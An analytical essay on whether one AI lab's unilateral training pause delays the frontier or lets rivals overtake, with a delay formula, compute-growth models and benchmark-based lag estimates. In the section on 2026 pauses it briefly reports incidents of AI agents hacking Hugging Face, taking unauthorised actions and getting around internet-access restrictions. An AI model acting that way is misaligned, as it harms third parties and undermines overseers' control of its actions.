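# Whether one frontier AI lab's unilateral slowdown delays AI or only lets a rival go first

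## The argument that someone else will build it, and how to test it

The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near that level. Frontier labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies said that AI development needs to slow down. Each company could in theory have slowed its own work at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but their proposals depend on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on governments.

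The usual argument against a lab slowing down alone is that it would achieve little, because a competitor would soon build the same system. Unilateral restraint is a lab's decision to slow, pause or withhold something without any promise that rivals will do the same. The lab's work is replaceable to the degree that others would soon do it instead. If it is completely replaceable, the lab falls behind and the world gets the same AI on the same day, whereas a month's delay at the lab delays everyone by a month if its work isn't replaceable at all. Most real cases presumably fall in between, and a rough calculation can show where.

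### How the labs put it

Anthropic's fullest statement on a slowdown is *When AI builds itself*, a report published on 4 June 2026 about how much of the work of building new AI models the company already hands to Claude. *When AI builds itself* argues that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. A pause by one lab is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less". It would change which company is in front without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The report also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

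"Much less" is a fairly weak claim. It compares a lone pause with a global one, and Anthropic didn't give a number of months for either. Others made the claim stronger when they repeated it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* paraphrased it as shifting the frontier rather than slowing it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) turned it into a warning that rivals would simply race ahead. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepted that a single lab's pause would accomplish little and cited Anthropic's reasons for thinking so.

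OpenAI reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. The day before Anthropic's report, it argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with any one lab or company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that the following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed.

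In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reproduced in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the mood was that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

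The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. It explains well why a lab would be reluctant to slow down first, but it doesn't show that doing so is useless. In the version that seems to fit AI best, each player's caution adds a little to everyone's safety, even when only one player is cautious and is worse off for it. "We would lose too much" and "it wouldn't help" are therefore separate claims, though people who defend the labs tend to conflate them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes both in a single sentence, saying that a company that stops alone risks losing years of effort and its position among the leaders, and that the world ends up in as much danger as before. The second claim needs testing, and the paper gives no estimate to support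 it.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered bluntly that the labs "could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The same article quoted another critic, the economist Christian Catalini, asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, which is the labs' own argument applied to countries.

Other critics accept that rivals might carry on at first, but think a pause could still work. Suppose Anthropic stopped improving its models for three months, moved its staff to safety work, let outsiders verify the pause, and asked the other labs to join. These critics think OpenAI and Google would come under heavy pressure to follow, governments would take the warning seriously because the company had visibly given something up, and labs further back couldn't make up much ground in that time. Their favourite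 precedent is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to announce a model called Mythos but keep it from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. They think withholding the model alarmed governments at least as much as its abilities did.

Defenders of Anthropic reasonably reply that a company can send that signal only once. They add that Mythos posed a danger anyone could understand, whereas a general pause would rest on vaguer worries. And a lab that gives up its customers and standing may also lose influence over any later, coordinated pause. Both sides are guessing about how rivals and governments would react. Part of the critics' case is about delay, since a rival that slows down in sympathy would build the next system later. An estimate in months would miss the rest of their case, about laws and public alarm, which would matter even if the next system arrived on schedule.

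### From pretraining to release

To know what a pause would delay, we need to know how a lab spends its year. Work on a new model usually begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that this stage can last months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

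Large pretraining runs take chips away from other work. According to Transformer's account of estimates by Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If GPT-5, which it released that summer, had continued the growth in size of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would probably have tied up about half of those chips for three months. The company needed them to answer users' requests and run experiments. So when a lab postpones a pretraining run, it frees chips and researchers for other work. How far the pause sets the lab back depends a good deal on whether that work advances the next model.

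After pretraining, the lab uses reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks. In one common form, human raters score the model's answers and the training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. The lab then tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, sometimes with outside groups. In internal deployment, the company's own staff start using the model, including for AI research, often before any customer sees it. Release comes last and may happen in steps, first to a few selected organisations and later to the general public.

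A lab can hold back at any of these points. Anthropic held back at the last step in 2022, when it decided not to release its first Claude model. In November 2026 it held back at the first step by moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Both decisions count as slowing down, though they delay different things.

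### When a capability "arrives"

People who say that AI will arrive anyway often don't specify what they mean by "arrive". They could mean the day a lab first has a model with a given capability, perhaps unannounced. They could also mean the day the public can use it, which comes later, if at all, or the day by which several labs have it, after which no single company can withdraw or contain it.

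The gaps between these dates can be large. Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but did not. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said Anthropic had finished training the model and was using it to generate training data and to help train a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other press reports at the time pointed to disappointing results instead, so SemiAnalysis's account is uncertain. If it was right, the model was already improving Anthropic's products while customers had no access to it.

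Mythos is a clearer example. Amodei wrote in an October 2026 post on X, quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, that Anthropic held the model back from February to June. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees about working with an early version. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Even so, the model was already speeding up work inside the company while the public waited for it.

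Which date matters most depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to break into computers, it is the date the public gets access. If the worry is that AI will help build its successors faster than anyone can check them, it is the date the model first exists and a lab's staff begin using it. If the worry is that nobody will be able to enforce a rule once many companies have the same system, it is the date several labs have it.

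A lab that withholds a new capability can delay public access by months without delaying when the capability is first developed. Elon Musk described this kind of slowdown in September, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. This should do little to reassure someone whose main fear is self-improving AI.

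### "Just as soon" and "from someone worse"

The labs' argument also comes in two versions. In one, the capability will arrive just as soon without them, and in the other, someone worse will build it. Either can be true without the other. Suppose the leading lab stops for good and an equally careful competitor builds the capability two months later than the leader would have. The world gains two months, and the builder is no less careful. If the competitor is reckless, the world still gains two months, but that delay has to be weighed against having a worse builder.

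The second version therefore needs separate evidence that the next lab in line is less careful and that it matters much who gets there first. Amodei argues for the second point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that where many actors can build powerful AI, the way they build it matters enormously, since the developer chooses the safeguards, the tests and whether to hold a model back. He also thinks that a leading company can pull others towards good practice, for instance because job candidates tell the firms they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that racing at the front induces others to race, and that a company can spread good habits from second place. Amodei partly accepts that a company can do this from second place, but says the effect is weaker.

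A more specific form of the "someone worse" argument concerns authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His own figures undermine this as an argument against one American lab pausing. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If one US lab stops and the others carry on, the next to build the technology will almost certainly be another US lab, however long the pause lasts. The argument is stronger against a slowdown by all the American labs at once, and Amodei may have meant that, or not building AI at all. Anthropic's June wording, about the least cautious actors, also covers domestic rivals, but Anthropic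 is hardly a neutral judge of whether they are less cautious. OpenAI, at least, promised within days to match Anthropic's September commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

Even if both versions were true, whether they justify going ahead would still be a moral question. The timing claim can be tested without answering that question.

### A rule for the delay

For a given capability, such as carrying out a month of software work without help, month 0 is the date when the leading lab would have reached it with no restraint. Three quantities then determine how restraint affects the frontier.

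- Own delay, d: how much later the restrained lab itself reaches the capability.
- Lag, L: how long after the leader the next lab would have reached it if nobody had held back.
- Follower shift, s: how much later (positive) or earlier (negative) the next lab arrives because of the leader's restraint.

Without restraint the capability first exists at month 0. With restraint, the leader arrives at month d and the next lab at month L + s. The capability now first exists when the earlier of the two arrives, so the frontier delay D is

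D = min(d, L + s)

The replacement rate, R = 1 − D/d, is the share of the lab's own delay that rivals cancel, where d is the lab's delay and D is the resulting delay to the frontier. Each month the lab delays also delays the frontier by a month if R = 0, but only sets the lab back if R = 100%.

The follower shift is the easiest of the three to forget, and it can be positive or negative. The next lab may have been learning from the leader's published methods and products, so it slows when the leader stops. Amodei wrote that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which, if true, is a reason to expect s to be above zero. Or the next lab may hire the leader's frustrated staff, win its customers, and arrive sooner. Game-theory models of such races don't all give the same result.

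Suppose the leader's restraint costs it three months (d = 3) and the next lab was two months behind (L = 2).

| Follower shift s | Next lab arrives | Restrained lab arrives | Frontier delay D | Replacement rate R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | month 2 | month 3 | 2 months | 33% |
| +1 | month 3 | month 3 | 3 months | 0% |
| −1 | month 1 | month 3 | 1 month | 67% |

A one-month change in the follower's response moves the replacement rate from a third to either zero or two thirds. In each row, the capability still arrives later than it would have without the slowdown. To cancel the delay, the next lab would have to make up its full two-month lag. If it gained three months, D would be −1, and the capability would arrive a month earlier than if the leader had not slowed down.

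The pause also delays the date by which both labs have the capability. Without it, the second lab caught up in month 2, but in every row of the table both labs have the capability only by month 3. A rival that overtakes the paused lab cancels part of the delay to the first arrival, but this doesn't help the paused lab get there sooner.

A short pause also needn't change who is in front. As long as d is smaller than L + s, the leader still arrives first, D equals d, and R is zero. If Anthropic led by three months, if its whole six-week postponement carried through to the finished model, and if nobody else reacted, the frontier would move by the full six weeks and no rival would go first. (Those are large ifs. Even the delay rests on Anthropic's word because, as Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside the company saw the original November date.) Anthropic's lead would shrink by half, to about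 six weeks. Anthropic seems to have accepted a similar loss with Mythos, which Amodei says probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The June claim that a lone pause would change who is in front therefore depends on the pause being longer than the lead.

The claim looks much stronger for a long pause. Once d exceeds L + s, the rival arrives first and further waiting adds nothing to D. With a lag of two months and no follower shift, a three-month pause, a one-year pause and a permanent one all delay the frontier by two months. The replacement rate R, however, rises from 33% to 83% and then towards 100%. R is therefore misleading without the length of the pause, because rivals can cancel almost all of a permanent pause that still delays the frontier by two months.

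Two months may not be worth much. Amodei hopes a coordinated slowdown would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, time that developers could spend on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. If the leading American labs really are only a few months apart, no single lab can add a year by stopping unless its absence slows the others a great deal. In that case, Anthropic's "much less" is about right, and the stronger claim that a lone pause merely shifts the frontier understates the delay by L + s months.

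The same arithmetic works for the date of public access, as long as all three quantities refer to release dates, but the answer can be very different. For example, if a lab finishes a model on time and withholds it for four months, its own delay is zero for the frontier and four months for public access.

One important simplification in the rule is that it treats all the dates as certain. Suppose the next lab is equally likely to be level with the leader or four months behind. The average lag is still two months, so the rule gives a delay of two months when d = 3 and there is no follower shift. But the actual frontier delay would be either zero or three months, an average of one and a half. Uncertainty about the lag generally lowers the expected delay in this way, because a long lag can't raise D above d, while a short one can reduce it to zero.

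The rule also assumes a single next lab. If there are several, the frontier is delayed only until the first of them reaches it, and that may not be the lab that was originally second. Suppose the second lab slips from month 2 to month 3 in response to the pause, but a third lab stays on schedule for month 2.5. Then D is 2.5 months rather than 3. The next sections cover the lab's own delay (d), then L and s.

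## How much a pause delays the lab that pauses

If a lab postpones a training run by six weeks, its own delay in reaching a later capability, d, depends on the capability and on what the lab does in the meantime. The delay may be close to the full six weeks for the model whose training it put off, but only a few days for a capability that is still a year or two away.

### What goes on during a pause

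Anthropic postponed only the start of pretraining for its next model, from November to January. Its researchers could still test methods on small models and improve existing models through RL, Amodei said in a footnote to his November essay, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in the Russian magazine Profile. He expected this smaller-scale work to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

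During a pause, the lab can still use its chips for experiments, RL or answering customers' requests. Experiments and RL may shorten the remaining work. Serving customers brings in money, which helps the next model only indirectly.

A lab also usually owns more chips by the time it resumes. Suppose its computing power doubles every six months. Over a six-week pause, it grows by about 17%, so a run that would have taken 90 days on the chips the lab had in November takes about 77 days on the same share of the chips it has in January. The model is finished around four weeks late instead of six. Real runs won't match this calculation exactly, because new chips come in batches and the lab may prefer to train a bigger model rather than finish sooner.

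A late start also lets the lab use what it has learned in the meantime. If an experiment in December finds a more efficient way to train, a model whose training starts in January may be better than one started in November would have been. In that case, the lab falls less far behind in capability than if it had trained the same model late.

Some of Anthropic's other decisions probably add to the delay, so d could in principle exceed the length of the pause. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and running finished models. Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If these employees would otherwise have been improving the next model, the lab loses their work in addition to the six weeks, and continues to lose it after January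 if they don't return. Anthropic also assesses the safety of significant advances in its methods before using them in training.

### Gan's arrival formula

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a formula for how far a lab's progress slips when it uses less of its compute (its chips and the data centres and electricity that run them) for research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), defines full speed as the path a lab follows with its usual division of compute and no regulation.

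If the lab instead gives a constant share x of its compute to making models more capable, it reaches the end of the period in month T(x), where

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- x₀ is the research share at full speed, which Gan sets at 50%.
- T₀ is the length of the takeoff period at full speed, 18 months.
- ε is the research elasticity, which determines how much faster research goes with more compute. Gan uses ½, so a lab needs four times the compute to double its pace.
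- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, the research pace that a fixed share of the lab's compute can support before any help from better models. Gan has compute doubling every six months. With ε at ½, research capacity doubles every twelve, which makes γ equal to ln 2/12, or about 0.058.

The formula assumes that getting through the takeoff period requires a fixed total of research. The total a lab can do by month T at a constant share is proportional to e^(γT) − 1. A lab with a smaller share does less research each month, so it needs more months, but later months contribute more than earlier ones because compute has grown.

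Gan's example halves the research share from 50% to 25%, so x₀/x is 2 and its square root is 1.41. At full speed, e^(γT₀) is 2.83. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 1.41 and adding 1 gives 3.59, and ln(3.59)/γ is 22.1 months. Halving the lab's research compute for the whole period therefore produces a delay, d, of only 4.1 months.

If progress fell in proportion to compute, and compute never grew, the same cut would stretch the period to 36 months. With an elasticity of ½, half the compute still supports about 70% of the pace, which would shorten the period to 25.5 months. Growth in compute accounts for the rest of the difference. In Gan's model, even a drop in the research share to 7.7% delays the lab by only a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so American labs that give up a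 large share of their compute fall behind less than one might expect.

A pause is a different kind of cut, a complete stop for a short time, but the same equations can handle it. If a lab does no capability research for the first p months of the takeoff period and then returns to full speed, it finishes in the month T that satisfies

e^(γT) = e^(γT₀) + e^(γp) − 1

With a six-week stop (p = 1.38), the lab finishes at 18.5 months, a delay of about 15 days. The lab is a full six weeks behind on the day it resumes, but by the end of the period it has far more compute and can do as much research in 15 days as it could in six weeks at the start. A stop of the same length delays the lab by about a month if it begins in month 12, and by nearly the full six weeks if it comes just before the finish.

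Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities. He took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and assumed the elasticity, the growth of compute and the 50% share. Halving research moves arrival to 22.1 months if compute doubles every six months, as he assumes, to 23.4 if it doubles every year, and to 25.5 if it doesn't grow. The exact figure is therefore only a rough guide, but the delay is smaller than the cut whenever ε is below 1 or compute keeps growing.

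The delay is much larger if a pause slows the growth of compute itself. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The gap between the slowed path and the original one then widens for as long as compute grows slowly. The model assumes that AI won't rapidly improve itself without more chips, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. This larger delay could affect a lab whose pause drove away the investors it needed to fund new data centres, but not one that puts off a single run while it goes on buying chips.

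### What the labs stopped in 2026

Leading labs announced at least four training pauses in the second half of 2026, each covering only part of the lab's work. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (RL), training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* links the hold to OpenAI's discovery that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and says the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

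By that description, neither measure covered pretraining or smaller experiments. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the big run, so the hold can't have delayed that release much. It may have delayed later models more.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after two incidents came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had stopped using its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) and had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. That would leave pretraining and ordinary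 RL running. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about three weeks after that post.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. During a training run on 20 September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it browse the web or run programs, for example.) The wording is ambiguous. Press reports took it to mean that all training of the latest models had stopped, but if "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, since a model in pretraining learns from data without using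 tools.

On either reading, OpenAI's researchers could no longer use their best models as agents, so this pause is more likely than the August ones to have slowed the whole lab. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It gave no date, so its announcement doesn't show how long the pause lasted.

Unlike the other three, Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was not prompted by an accident. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches found that a document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, said the company had "recently"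 chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Anthropic kept releasing products, with new versions of the Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Its staff may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. The objection is fair, because much research on controlling a model also makes it more useful.

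### A few days or a few weeks

The AI Futures Project published estimates for both of Anthropic's measures the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the group's model makes this figure slightly too low. If the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the takeoff period, his median estimate is that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

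Lifland puts the delay at two to three days, while Amodei considers six weeks substantial and expects other work to recover much less than all of it. They most likely had different capabilities in mind. Amodei seems to have meant the next model, which could well be a month late. Lifland meant later capabilities, and by then a lab has had more time to catch up. Gan's equations also give a short delay, only 15 days from a complete halt to research at the start of the takeoff period. Anthropic stopped much less of its research, so a delay of a few days is believable.

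Neither man had measured the delay. Amodei knows exactly what his company stopped, but he has reason to present it as a real sacrifice. Lifland's figure comes from a forecasting model, and his group wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic does.

The 14-day wait delays the lab more than the six-week postponement because it applies again with every new model and interrupts the process speeding up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A lab that can't use its newest model for two weeks has to keep working at the pace its previous model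 allows.

The delay from each wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose research would go 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does what would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so it loses nearly five days. After three such models, it is two weeks behind. If a new model barely helps with research, the lab loses almost no time by waiting, so the rule has its greatest effect when AI is doing most of the research. The later of Lifland's two milestones presumably slips further because the lab goes through more waits before reaching it.

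The estimate also depends on how the lab applies the rule. Lifland modelled a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier lab. His median estimates of the delay were about two months and three and a half to five months. But he called it generous to assume that such a wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A lab would lose less time if it improved its research model in many small steps and counted few of them as advancing the frontier.

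It is less clear whether these figures describe one lab or the whole frontier. Lifland doesn't say, where he gives the figures, whether rival labs keep the same wait. The example trajectory he links to for the longer wait includes a leading American lab and, apparently, a Chinese one, but it doesn't show what other American labs do. If all the leading labs observe the rule, two and four weeks are delays to the frontier. If only Anthropic does, they are better read as estimates of d, and the frontier delay could be smaller because a competitor without a waiting period might arrive first.

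### Catching up afterwards

Some opponents of pauses argue that a lab that pauses will make up the lost time. During the pause, chips get cheaper and more plentiful and methods improve, so when the lab resumes it can jump to a much larger training run than its last one. This unused potential is usually called a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how much more capable the leading labs could make their systems at short notice if they wanted to and were allowed to.

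AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that pauses for six months returns to that curve soon after it resumes, so d shrinks towards zero. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so the lab stays six months behind where it would have been. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where, and doubts that any historical case is similar enough to settle it. Gan's model also falls between the two, with a lab making up part of the pause as its compute grows.

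There are good reasons to doubt that a lab would fully recover the time lost to a pause. Labs learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a very large run goes better if the lab completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, and they speed up research directly. A lab that pauses gets all of these later. It also may not be able to make up for a missed run by inventing better methods. AI Impacts suspects that staff who scale up training runs can't easily switch to this research, and asks why a lab that could have made faster progress on methods wasn't already doing so.

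These replies apply much more strongly to a long, general halt than to Anthropic's six-week pause. A lab that postpones one pretraining run while continuing its experiments, RL and sales loses little experience or revenue. It will probably recover most of the lost time, as Lifland's estimate implies. If a lab stopped all research for a year, it would miss a whole round of learning from large runs and probably lose many of its researchers.

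The overhang argument also partly conflicts with another common objection to pausing alone, which is that the lab would lose its lead. A lab that can quickly catch up with its original schedule loses little of its lead, though it may lose some customers in the meantime. If it can't catch up, its lead shrinks, but then the pause has delayed it. Both objections can be partly true of the same pause, but they can't both be fully true.

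A more serious worry is that overhang moves progress to a worse time. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause which begins and ends too early may add no time to the critical period when models are most dangerous, or may even shorten it. AI Impacts also thinks time is worth more near the end, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the danger. A lab that paused for six weeks now and made up the time by rushing through that later period could be worse off than if it had never paused.

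What the pause achieves depends on how the lab used the six weeks. According to Mathur, Anthropic wanted the time to improve its models' alignment and to better protect their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft. It had already set up heavily restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the extra weeks produce further safeguards before training starts in January, the next model will be safer from theft even if Anthropic later makes up all the lost time.

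## How far behind the next lab is

To estimate the next lab's lag, L, we need both a scale that covers different labs' models and the date each lab reached a given point on it. The dates are harder to find, because labs announce the day they release a model but rarely the day they first had it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating how hard each test is from the models that have taken several of them. The core of the method, set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is a formula for the share of a test that a model should get right:

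expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − β)))

C is the model's capability, β is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C that best fit the results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The units are arbitrary. When Epoch launched the index, though, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, a model two points ahead can complete tasks about a third longer.

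Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model has led for 100 days.

The 17 changes of leader include labs overtaking their own models, so the seven-week figure does not measure how far one lab trails another. In Epoch's September 2026 data, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. OpenAI held the lead for three spells of six to seven months each, during which it replaced its own best model, and those replacements don't show how far behind Google and Anthropic were. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs from March 2023 to November 2026.

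### From points to months

The quickest way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in scores by the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It had earlier estimated a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024.

In September 2026, Anthropic's new model scored 165 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. At 14 to 15 points a year, gaining two points takes 1.6 to 1.7 months, so Anthropic was about seven weeks behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It therefore took at most 67 days to match Astra, which is roughly consistent with the seven-week estimate.

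The agreement is partly luck, because a two-point gap is smaller than the error in the scores. Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points on either side, so Anthropic could have been level with OpenAI or several months behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, showed Astra tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 that month.

The rate is uncertain too. Strictly, it should be the follower's rate, since the follower has to close the gap. Globaia reports that METR's study of Anthropic found the company's models, including unreleased ones, had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025. At that rate, two points take about 25 days. But METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal tests and isn't directly comparable with the public one, according to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*. When METR added other labs' models, its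 estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4.

Fable 5.2's score is also about six points above the trend that Epoch fitted in September, which may be a sign of faster progress, but one model isn't enough to tell. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds results, which can change existing scores. GPT-4 scored 126 in the September edition and 122 in November's, so comparing scores across editions is risky.

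We can measure the lag without using the rate by counting the days from each lead-taking model's release until another company released a model that scored at least as high. These are the eight most recent cases in Epoch's September data, with Astra added.

| Leading model | Released | First match from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
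| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 86 |

Across all 17 models that have led since GPT-4, the median wait was 86 days. Nine of the waits lasted between six and sixteen weeks. The shortest was 16 days and the longest 216. The waits aren't independent, since Gemini 3 Pro ended four of them.

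Small differences in score can greatly change these waits. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had the longest wait because no other company matched its score of 147.06 until November. But xAI's Grok 4 had scored 146.91 in July, 84 days after o3's release. Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.09 points, and counting that as a match cuts the wait from 126 days to 56. In an earlier edition of the index, Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so OpenAI still had the lead at the end of June. Counting near-ties as matches would shorten the typical lag, probably to about two months.

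The spread of these waits matters as well as the median. Suppose the wait for the next lab is equally likely to be any of the 17, and nobody reacts to the pause. If the leader arrives six weeks late, the frontier arrives 39 days late on average, so rivals cancel about 7% of the delay. If the leader is three months late, the average frontier delay is 69 days, and rivals cancel about a quarter. If it is a year late, the average is 88 days, and rivals cancel about three quarters.

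### Chinese and open-weight models

Most Chinese labs publish the weights of at least some of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can then run those models, and nobody can withdraw them. The lag of these open-weight models is a poor estimate of L for a single American lab, since another American lab will usually catch up first. The lag is more useful for estimating when a capability will be outside any company's control, or how much time all the American labs could gain by stopping together.

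Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was near its narrowest in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's o1-mini after 130 days. Of the 17 cases, this was the only one in which a Chinese lab was the first to match the leader.

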